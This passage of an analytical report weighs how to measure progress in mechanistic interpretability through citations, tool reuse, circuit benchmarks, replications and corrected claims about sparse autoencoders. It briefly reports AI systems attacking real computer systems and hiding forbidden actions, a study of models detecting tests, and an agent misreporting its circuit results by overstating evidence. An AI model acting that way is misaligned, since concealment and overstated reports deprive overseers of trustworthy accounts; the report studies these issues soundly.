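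normalised citations per author = (papers ÷ authors) × average normalised score per paper

How a paper's score is split among its authors doesn't affect this average, but the split is needed to compare groups, such as newcomers and experienced researchers. The table applies the measure to an invented field.

| | Early year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20 | 100 | 5-fold |
| Different authors | 40 | 250 | 6.25-fold |
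| All citations within two years | 300 | 3,000 | 10-fold |
| Raw citations per author | 7.5 | 12 | up 60% |
| Outside citations per paper | 6 | 9 | up 50% |
| Outside citations per paper, machine learning average | 4 | 6 | up 50% |
| Normalised score per paper | 1.5 | 1.5 | unchanged |
| Normalised citations per author | 0.75 | 0.60 | down 20% |

Each researcher's influence relative to the rest of machine learning fell, because each paper was exactly as influential by that measure as before and each author was responsible for fewer papers. Raw citations give the misleading impression that each researcher became much more influential.

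The first factor in the formula, papers per author, probably grows at a similar rate across fields. Li and colleagues found that paper counts grew faster in computer science and AI than in mathematics and physics, and that faster growth in the number of authors explained 94 to 98 per cent of the gap. If interpretability is similar, any large gain in influence per researcher would have to come from the second factor, the score per paper.

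The average citation score is very sensitive to single papers when the field is small. If 12 of the 13 conference papers from 2023 had a score of 1 and the other had a score of 40, the average would be 4. A more stable alternative, based on the same idea as the citation success index (CSI), is to score each paper by the proportion of same-year machine learning papers that have fewer citations. But on that scale, a paper that changes the field scores barely higher than one that is well known. Analysts should calculate both measures and have little confidence in a trend that appears in only one.

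Even a careful citation-based measure would, like papers per author, leave out people who published nothing that year and results that companies keep private. Researchers often use a tool without citing it, and a finding that later turns out to be wrong keeps its citations. Writing style may also affect citation counts. Rangarajan and Krishnan compared the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers with the least-cited tenth and found that the abstracts of the most-cited papers were easier to read on 12 of 15 measures, although the differences were small.

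### What research teams say about their own progress

Interpretability researchers are often less impressed by their field than its citations would suggest. In the NLP survey, people who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for progress in NLP than people who did not. Respondents who read more interpretability work, or used its concepts more often, were also more critical. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, or that they may be judging the average paper while outsiders have read only the best ones.

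Two of the best-known teams have since changed direction. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Nanda opened a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example from Anthropic, a study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

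Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach, while tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful.

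Several of the reasons Lindsey gives in the update are about rising demand. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so it is riskier to rely on reading their output. A team could reasonably change its priorities for these reasons even if its earlier research had gone well.

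Other insiders are more positive about progress, or have different doubts. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes an "incredible" pace of technical innovation and a fast-growing number of successes, but says that people in the field are used to scepticism or dismissal from others. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that the outlook is better than they feared because individual neurons are often understandable. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, says that this evidence had convinced him too.

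Heavy citation is compatible with insiders' doubts because citations measure how often other researchers refer to a piece of work compared with other work of the same age, while the teams are judging how close they are to a goal, such as explaining a whole model or detecting deception reliably. A field could be the most cited in machine learning and still be far from either goal. If Cammarata is right about superposition, the papers that established it were very influential but also led many people in a less productive direction. Citation counts would reflect only the influence, and would include citations from papers that now dispute the idea.

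Timing widens the gap further, because a team decides what to do next based on recent experiments, some of them unpublished, while the citations available in 2024 mostly went to ideas from several years earlier. The teams' judgements can also be wrong, and they depend on what a team values. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of DeepMind's announcement doubted that anyone can predict which research will matter, and pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen the effects of their work. By that argument, a team that abandons open-ended research because it has no clear benefit may be giving up its most valuable output.

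The change of priorities will also affect later measurements. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has put significant effort into investigating recent incidents, and such investigations may attract few academic citations even when they are useful. If the team spends more time this way, its citations per person could fall while its work does more to make models safe.

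## Tools, datasets and reuse of earlier results

Reuse is a stricter test than citation because it shows that later work depended on earlier work. Researchers who run experiments on someone else's software, or test a method against someone else's circuit, would otherwise have had to do that work themselves.

Researchers in this field reuse software, released artefacts and findings. Software libraries save them programming by providing code for reading and changing a model's activations. Artefacts such as trained SAEs save them computation. Findings save them analysis when they start from a circuit that another team has worked out, or use that circuit to check whether a new method gives the right answer.

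### The main releases

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, which had an internal tool called Garcon for looking inside models. He found very little outside the company that did the same job. TransformerLens loads an open model, records any activations the user chooses, and lets the user change them as the model runs. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dates the project to August 2022.

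NNsight followed in about October 2023. It separates an experiment from the model it runs on, so a user can send the same code to a shared server that holds a model too large for most universities (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). In the paper's example, which switches on three neurons, NNsight needs three lines of code where the standard method needs six.

SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs, came out around April 2024. On 31 July that year, Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of trained SAEs. It covers every layer of two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 and some layers of a third. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) states that the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) followed on 19 December 2025, with SAEs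 for the newer Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* notes that the team had by then given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a feature, see which texts activate it and try strengthening it in a model. Johnny Lin created it in 2023. Users can search more than 50 million features and similar objects from teams that include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba (Neuronpedia, 2026). The site has also generated attribution graphs since 29 May 2025, when Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library.

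The table shows public usage figures for the three general libraries, taken from Ecosyste.ms and two similar trackers, SourcePulse's *SAELens* and DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026). Stars are bookmarks that users add on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

| Library | Stars, mid-2024 | Stars, later | Downloads a week, spring 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 954 | about 2,000 (August 2025) | 19,350 | Ecosyste.ms, SourcePulse, DepScope |
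| SAELens | 53 | 1,220 (February 2026) | 18,241 | Ecosyste.ms, SourcePulse, DepScope |
| NNsight | 155 | 626 (August 2025) | 6,807 | Ecosyste.ms, SourcePulse, DepScope |

### What stars, downloads and graph counts measure

A star takes one click, and people rarely remove it when they stop using a library, so a library's star count can rise even as its use falls. The Linux Foundation also warns that projects can inflate their star counts. Likes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face are a similar measure. Gemma Scope had 163 by May 2025, as shown at the top of nielsr's *Link model to paper* (2024), but this is not a count of research projects that used it.

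Downloads seem closer to actual use. SAELens downloads rose about thirtyfold in under two years, from 2,577 a month in mid-2024 to 18,241 a week, or about 79,000 a month. The number of researchers using SAEs almost certainly did not rise that much. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate". PyPI is the index from which people install Python libraries. A computer that keeps a saved copy of a library does not download it again, which lowers the count. Mirrors, which are servers that copy the index, can distort the count in either direction. According to PyPI Stats, a download tracker, mirrors probably hide some use of common packages and inflate the counts of less common ones, which would include interpretability libraries.

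Many downloads are automated. Software tests, for example, may reinstall a library every time somebody changes the code. A commercial tracker, also called PyPI Stats, lets customers filter out known automated tools, but according to the tracker, most test systems use the same installers as people do. *PyPI Download Counts*, a 2013 message explaining why the index had stopped displaying download numbers, attributed about a quarter of all downloads to one known mirroring script.

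Installing one library can also add to the download count of another. SAELens requires TransformerLens, so installing SAELens normally installs both. If every SAELens download triggered a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 of the 19,350 weekly TransformerLens downloads came from other sources.

Even a download by a person may not lead to research. The TransformerLens documentation sends beginners to online exercises, one of which has them replicate a well-known circuit. A class of 30 students could add 30 stars and several hundred downloads, because an online notebook often reinstalls its libraries at the start of each session. The training is useful, and some students may later write papers, but the exercises themselves aren't research output.

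The number of attribution graphs has the same weakness. Anyone can produce a graph on Neuronpedia in a few seconds by typing a sentence. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported almost 5,000 graphs on the site by 13 June 2025. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint post by five organisations, put the total at over 7,000 that August. The rate therefore fell from about 330 a day in the first two weeks to roughly 40 a day over the next eight. That looks more like curiosity after a launch than steady research use, although the count leaves out graphs that researchers made on their own computers.

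A list of papers that used a tool is more informative. The TransformerLens documentation names eight pieces of research, including a paper on grokking and one on automated circuit discovery. Nanda, who created the tool, is an author of five of them, and reuse by a tool's creator is weaker evidence that it helped the rest of the field. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes a preprint in which Giuseppe Birardi automated the slow job of grouping the features in Neuronpedia's graphs into concepts. Such examples show that researchers use these tools, but nobody has collected them systematically enough to give a rate.

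### The career of one circuit

The best-documented example of a reused finding is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* in 2022. In the IOI task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

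In the circuit, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to stop later heads from attending to "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence as the prediction. The full circuit has 26 attention heads, according to the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

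The IOI circuit was first a discovery about one model and later became a reference answer for testing other people's methods. Programs that find circuits automatically have to be tested on a case where the right answer is known, and this was one of the few available. *IBCircuit* (2026) used IOI and a task called Greater-Than because earlier papers had studied both, which allowed a fair comparison. *Beyond Components* (2025) used IOI as its main benchmark and added two other tasks to see whether its method worked more generally.

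*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, calls IOI "the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature". To validate the toolkit, its developers ran six discovery algorithms on GPT-2 small and compared the highest-scoring heads with the known ones. A high score alone would not have shown that the algorithms had found the right heads.

The IOI task also suits other kinds of study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for features that separate the model's successes from its failures. It used IOI because the answer is a single word, the names and places are easy to vary, and GPT-2 small gets only about 80 per cent of the prompts right, which leaves enough failures to examine. Researchers have also used the task to check whether their tools work on Mamba, a type of language model that is not a transformer.

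Three other circuits have been reused in similar ways. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used all four as its human-identified references. The sizes below are numbers of connections between components, except for Acronym, where they are numbers of attention heads.

| Task | What the model has to predict | Size of circuit | Year of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
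| IOI | The name of the recipient | 963 connections | 2022 |
| Greater-Than | An end year later than the start year | 235 connections | 2023 |
| Docstring | The next part of the documentation for a Python function | 24 connections | 2023 |
| Acronym | A letter of an acronym | 8 heads | 2024 |

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness, the usual score for circuits, can be used to pick the better of two candidates. It measures how well the model's output is preserved when researchers replace the signals outside the circuit. The team made altered copies of each known circuit, all the same size, by swapping some components for others. They checked which copies best reproduced the intact model's answers on new prompts. They also compared circuits found by four automated methods. In those comparisons, the worse candidate got the better score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on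 the method.

### Accumulated knowledge or a few small examples

Geng and colleagues' study is good evidence that knowledge accumulates. They could test the score separately from the search for circuits only because others had already spent months analysing the four tasks by hand. The old IOI circuit still gave the same answer as the full model on 99 per cent of their new prompts. Without it, they would have had to find and defend their own circuit first.

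Researchers can also use earlier accounts of circuits to compare tools. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Goodfire re-examined the Greater-Than circuit with attribution graphs and got a somewhat different picture from the original. Some features favoured larger numbers whatever the starting year, and one promoted even numbers after an odd starting year, which doesn't help with the task.

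These tasks may be popular partly because they are convenient. *CircuitKIT* used GPT-2 small partly because it was the only size at which all six algorithms fitted comfortably in memory. But a method that recovers a circuit in GPT-2 small may fail on a larger model, and developers who keep testing on the same circuit may end up tuning their methods to it. The IOI task is also narrow. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), the whole dataset is built from seven sentence templates.

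The IOI circuit is also now too well known to be a reliable test of AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude named the IOI paper and listed the main types of head from memory. An agent could therefore appear to rediscover the circuit without analysing the model.

Small models dominate the wider literature too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research and recorded the largest open model each studied. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 per cent. More capable open models existed by then. The team suspected that researchers used the weaker ones partly because large models are difficult to run.

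On balance, work building on IOI has added more to methods than to knowledge of how language models work. Later papers had a good way to test circuit-finding programs, and several improved on it, but many produced another method for finding a known circuit. *Beyond Patching*, from November 2026, broadens the work somewhat by using eleven tasks in both GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of open models. IOI is still its template task, with 15 rewordings of each prompt where the others have five. The broadening would be more convincing if researchers used these methods to find new circuits in larger models and others built on those findings.

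Attribution graphs may also be getting a standard example, the Dallas prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced it again in the small model Gemma 2 2B, and Birardi's preprint tested its automated grouping on prompts about American state capitals. In April 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) also used the Dallas graph to introduce an extended form of circuit tracing from the Chinese team OpenMOSS.

### Measuring a reuse rate

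These cases are all examples of reuse, so they cannot show how common it is. For that, an analyst would need a rate that covers every paper in the field:

reuse rate = papers whose main experiment depends on an earlier release ÷ all papers that report an experiment

A paper depends on a release if, without it, the authors would have had to build a substitute or run a different experiment. "Release" means a tool, artefact or finding from interpretability research. General software such as PyTorch is excluded because counting it would put the rate close to 100 per cent from the start. Papers that meet this definition count even if they criticise the release. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, tests SAEs from Gemma Scope, its sequel and two Chinese collections, and could not have examined those SAEs if nobody had published them.

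Much of the search could be automated. A program can scan a paper's published code for lines that import TransformerLens, SAELens or NNsight, or that load the Gemma Scope files. It can then search the methods section for named circuits and datasets, which import lines don't show. Both steps have precedents. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues classified papers by the model they studied, and Hugging Face has published a list of software projects that depend on its main library. In biology, *Quantifying data reuse in proteomics using PRIDE downloads statistics* measured data reuse on a much larger scale, using 159.3 million download records.

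Matching names automatically can produce serious errors. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* links 13 scientific papers to an obscure data-mapping package called gemma, but at least one of them, about bacterial genomes, almost certainly used a different program with the same name. A search for "Gemma" in interpretability papers would also fail to distinguish Google's model from the SAEs trained on it. Imports can mislead too, because authors may load a library for a minor check, or copy its code into their own files without importing it.

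Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the papers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program flags 80 of a year's 200 papers as reusing earlier work, a rate of 40 per cent. A reader checks 40 of the flagged papers and finds real reuse in 36 (90 per cent), then checks 40 of the unflagged papers and finds reuse in 10 (25 per cent). The corrected estimate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = 102 papers, a reuse rate of 51 per cent.

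The sample needs to cover each year separately, because if more authors publish their code over time, the program will find more imports even when reuse is constant. It would also help to record whether the paper shares an author with the release, and how old the release is. The field is changing quickly if people mostly reuse last year's tools, but it may have stopped producing anything better if they mostly reuse a circuit from 2022.

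The share of papers that reuse earlier tools, datasets or results would be near zero for 2020, because hardly any existed to reuse, so some rise by 2025 is almost guaranteed. The share also doesn't measure how much work reuse saved, since half the papers in a field could depend on a library that saved each project only an afternoon. To estimate how reuse affects output per researcher, an analyst would have to ask researchers how long each project would have taken without the reused material, and treat the answers as rough.

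### Dependence on a few tools

A high reuse rate could come from many tools or from one. Among SAE libraries, SAELens has 1,220 stars, compared with 695 for SourcePulse's *sparsify* and 322 for SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning*. If stars tracked use and the three counts came from the same date, SAELens would account for a little over half the combined use of the three.

The tools also depend on one another, as the link between SAELens and TransformerLens shows. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia uses SAELens heavily and runs several models through NNsight. Circuit-tracer can now use NNsight as well. Decode Research maintains both SAELens and Neuronpedia, so the field relies on a few people as well as a small amount of code.

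Concentration saves effort because researchers who share a library can compare results, run one another's code and spend less time writing their own. It can also help teams divide up work. For the joint post on attribution graphs, four teams split the work of building and testing eleven designs of transcoder, the relative of the SAE that the graphs use. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, says this avoided duplicated work and thinks one team would have been slower. This is the organisers' own account, but this kind of cooperation would raise λ, the effect of having more people at once.

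An error in shared software can affect many papers. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, August 2026) describes checking a new interpretability program against existing ones on more than 50 models. The comparison revealed several cases where other programs gave incorrect outputs. A study that checks an earlier result with the same faulty software could repeat the error and appear to confirm the result.

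An analyst could report how concentrated reuse is among tools alongside the reuse rate. One way to measure this is to square each tool's share of the papers that reuse something, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. If three tools have shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the result is 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2, which means reuse is about as concentrated as it would be with two equally popular tools.

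### Counting the same work twice

A tool is an output in the year its developers release it and an input to later research. Counting both the tool and the additional papers it made possible as output credits the same work twice.

Suppose ten researchers each write two papers a year, or 40 in total over two years. If two of them instead spend the first year building a library, the group writes 16 papers that year. With the library, each of the ten writes 2.5 papers in the second year, which brings the two-year total to 41. The library has so far gained them one paper. An analyst who also counts the library as equal to the four papers its developers gave up would report an output of 45 and a gain of five.

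The simplest way to avoid this is to count only final results and include the developers in the headcount. The library then counts only through the papers it helped to produce. In the example, output per researcher falls from 2 to 1.6 in the first year and rises to 2.5 in the second. The analyst therefore has to average over several years, or the building phase will look like a decline. This method gives developers no separate credit. A funder deciding whether to pay for another tool should compare its cost with the time it saves other people, without also counting the extra papers.

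Counting only paper authors as researchers would leave out work by other contributors to software tools and make output per researcher look too high. Snyk's *transformer-lens* listed 90 contributors to TransformerLens in September 2024, and Snyk's *sae-lens* listed 50 for SAELens that December. Many may have made only a small correction, but some did months of work and may never have been an author on an interpretability paper.

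## Replications and corrected results

A finding that turns out to be wrong should not count as output, however many papers cite it or build on it. But a researcher who spends six months repeating someone else's experiment to check it counts toward the headcount without adding a new finding, so a field will look less productive for a while after its researchers start checking results.

Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data. It takes fairly little work and mainly catches mistakes and missing files. Replication uses a new implementation, new data or a new model. It takes longer, but it can show whether a finding holds beyond the original experiment.

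Researchers have had little incentive to replicate or correct results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that people in machine learning rarely re-implement existing methods because a paper proposing a new one is much more likely to be published. They add that when failed attempts stay unpublished, other people waste time on the same ideas. Formal rewards for checking interpretability results are very recent. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 describes its reproducibility track as new, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes a long-running reproducibility challenge an official part of the conference that year.

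### Attribution graphs outside Anthropic

The best-documented replication in the field is of attribution graphs. Anthropic built the first ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. Several groups then rebuilt the method for open models, and 18 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research described the results on 6 August 2025.

Three implementations existed by then. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote Circuit Tracer, which worked with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B. EleutherAI independently released the Attribute library, and Goodfire built an internal version that it used on GPT-2. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings.

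On the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote the word "Austin", as Claude had. The graph also contained shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. In tests Lin describes on the model itself, suppressing the Texas features changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and adding a California feature changed it to Sacramento.

Anthropic had built its graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can affect every later layer of the model, and had found them better than transcoders that imitate one layer at a time. The groups also confirmed this advantage on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, although the gap was not dramatic.

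Results on arithmetic were less consistent. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show no helix, only "lookup table" features that respond to particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that transcoders may "shatter" such shapes, because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry. This conflict between methods is not a failed replication of Anthropic's experiment, but it does mean that a graph can predict a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model represents numbers.

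Another problem was error nodes, which represent the part of the model's activity that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Many graphs had so many that researchers could not trace the important circuits. Even a graph without this problem covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

This is good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but it is not fully independent, because Anthropic's researchers co-wrote the report and, according to Lin, spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method correctly. The report also gives examples instead of a success rate, so it does not show what share of findings survived.

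### A finding that holds in some models

Researchers have tested one of Anthropic's original findings, on rhyme, much more thoroughly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to follow a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the next line. Anthropic's team took this as evidence that the model chooses its rhyme in advance. When they injected a feature for a different word in a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

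At least four studies in 2026 looked for the same thing in open models:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Steering at the line break changes the rhyme in Gemma but not in Llama |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, at more than ten sizes | Rhyme information is present at the line break in all three families, but only Gemma 3 27B relies on it |
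| Jacopin | Four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights | No sign of a plan at the line break |

*What's the plan?* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) both found some planning. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) showed why planning is easy to overestimate. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in many models, but changing those activations had almost no effect on what most of the models wrote.

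*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most detailed negative result. When Jacopin injected a word's feature at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match. The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also copied the model's whole internal state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The new line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance.

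Jacopin calls the planning result "not recovered" at this scale rather than "refuted". The original paper did not report its steering strength, and the best strength in Jacopin's experiments varied 25-fold between setups. In one setup, swapping a single injected feature for another raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. A replicator who chose the wrong strength or feature could miss a real effect.

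The rhyme finding is therefore hard to mark as true or false. It still stands as a claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, partly because outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on that model, but it is too broad as a claim about language models in general. An analyst counting surviving results has to write down which claim they are counting before looking at the replications.

There is also no settled rule for deciding when two models contain the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment in four small models, each trained nine times from different random starting values. These heads appeared at about the same point in training every time, but their positions in the network varied considerably. The finding therefore replicates for what the heads do and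 when they form, but only partly for where they are.

### Thirty projects, checked by running the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested research on a larger scale with MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reruns a project's code and compares the results with the written claims. They gave it 30 mechanistic interpretability projects. Only ten were published repositories written by people. Another ten were an AI agent's attempts to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit, and the last ten were the agent's answers to open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

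At least 28 of the 30 projects (more than 90 per cent) had a reproducibility failure, and 24 (80 per cent) had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not match the results. Ten of the projects were human repositories and 20 were the agent's, so at least eight human repositories had a reproducibility failure. All 20 agent projects failed the coherence check on error bars and statistical tests, so the other four projects with coherence failures were human repositories.

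The results look less severe when measured by the share of individual checks passed. Human repositories passed 78.9 per cent, the agent's replications 75.0 per cent and its open-ended projects 75.7 per cent. The gap was much wider on error bars and statistical tests, where six of the ten human repositories passed.

Failing a reproducibility check is often weak evidence about whether a finding is true. The checks include whether the code contains duplicate blocks and whether the original software environment can be restored. In one human-written repository, on how models track characters' beliefs, a file would not open because it lacked a closing bracket, which is trivial to fix. Another, on removing concepts from models, lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper. This is more serious because outsiders cannot check those experiments, but it does not show that the results were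 wrong.

The scoring rule also makes some failure almost certain. A project fails on reproducibility if it fails any of up to eleven items, and it fails an item if any of three automated runs marks it as failed. If a project had a 79 per cent chance of passing each of ten items, independently, it would pass all ten only 9 per cent of the time. A failure rate above 90 per cent is therefore roughly what to expect if projects pass about four fifths of their checks. When Bai and colleagues required two of the three runs to agree on a failure, pass rates and agreement with human experts both rose.

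Some of the failures did concern results. In one project, the agent reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit after testing it on only the first 20 examples, while the score on the full dataset was 0.72. In another, it wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis although the circuit had retained minus 4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Both were the agent's own projects, so these errors are a reason to distrust AI-written research but are no evidence of what human researchers produced between 2020 and 2025.

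### Circuits that change with the examples

To find a circuit automatically, researchers usually run a model on many examples of a task and estimate how much each internal connection affects the answers. They then average these scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested how much the resulting circuit depends on choices that should not matter. They resampled the examples 100 times, paraphrased the prompts and changed the method's settings, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

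The circuits that Méloux and colleagues compared often differed greatly. Part of the variation came from the fast approximations that most researchers use, but even exact scores for a single connection varied widely from one example to the next. They recommend that researchers report how stable a circuit is along with the circuit itself, which few papers do.

The variation may arise partly because models handle a single task in several ways. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four standard tasks, such as using three people instead of two in the IOI sentences. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on each other's variant. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In the worst example they describe, a circuit's score fell from 0.93 to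 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth item in a list instead of the first.

Two circuits can also have different connections and work equally well. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Pairs that worked on each other's variants had a median overlap of 0.54. For circuits of equal size, this means about 30 per cent of each circuit's connections were missing from the other. Requiring a replication to recover the same connections would therefore exclude many circuits that explain the same behaviour.

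Other researchers think much of the instability is fixable or harmless. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, present a method that substantially reduces the variation from resampling. They argue that when a circuit scores very badly on a few individual examples, the cause is often how the score is defined. But they agree that rephrased prompts activate different circuits, and conclude that it may be hard to find one circuit that covers a whole task. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the connections that appear consistently. Their language-model circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections and were at least as accurate.

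On this evidence, most published circuits are narrower than their names suggest, but not false. Geng and colleagues found that the 2022 IOI circuit still matched the full model on 99 per cent of new prompts, which shows that careful work can hold up well on the kind of sentence it was designed for. The instability matters more for papers that present a single run of an automatic method on one dataset as the model's mechanism for a task.

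### Lower expectations of sparse autoencoders

Claims about SAEs were corrected more than any others in this period. Researchers had hoped that SAE features would match the concepts a model uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts to compare them with. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting when a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

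The difficult part of the test used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A classifier using a few SAE features should do well on such unfamiliar prompts if the features capture the right concepts. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these prompts. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

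Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The team had published more favourable results a few months earlier. The paper's two lead authors called the new results "substantially more negative" in a post about it, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, and said that promising gains kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare against. Many earlier studies that reported successes may have had the same weakness, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that they each examined one example and varied in how rigorously they compared alternatives. The two negative studies share two authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, so they are not entirely independent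 evidence.

The organisers of the BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge point to work in which SAEs and several other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A method that finds structure in such a network may also find structure that isn't there in a trained one. Jacopin's steering experiment passed this test. Its effect was almost ten million times the baseline in the trained Gemma, but at most 99 times the baseline in versions with random or shuffled weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

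People who still use SAEs have several replies. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, blame the training data. They argue that an SAE trained on all kinds of text uses its limited number of features for common, generic patterns, and theirs reconstructed activations better when they trained it only on medical text. BlackboxNLP cites a 2025 paper which found SAEs good for steering models if researchers select the right features. Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in a dataset, such as harmless prompts that ended in a bracket more often than harmful ones, and expected them to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. The harmful-intent test also relied on the assumption that a classifier using a few recognisable concepts works better on unfamiliar prompts. If that assumption is wrong, even perfect SAEs might have done worse.

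These replies defend SAEs as one tool among several, which is much less than researchers had hoped for in 2023. It would still be wrong to exclude every SAE paper when measuring output. A paper that showed how to train a more accurate SAE may be entirely correct, but the improvement is less valuable if SAEs do not help with the tasks people wanted them for. A replication rate would not measure this loss of value.

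### Output adjusted for results that survive

The simplest adjustment multiplies output by the share of results that hold up:

survival-adjusted output per researcher = (results × share that survive) ÷ researchers

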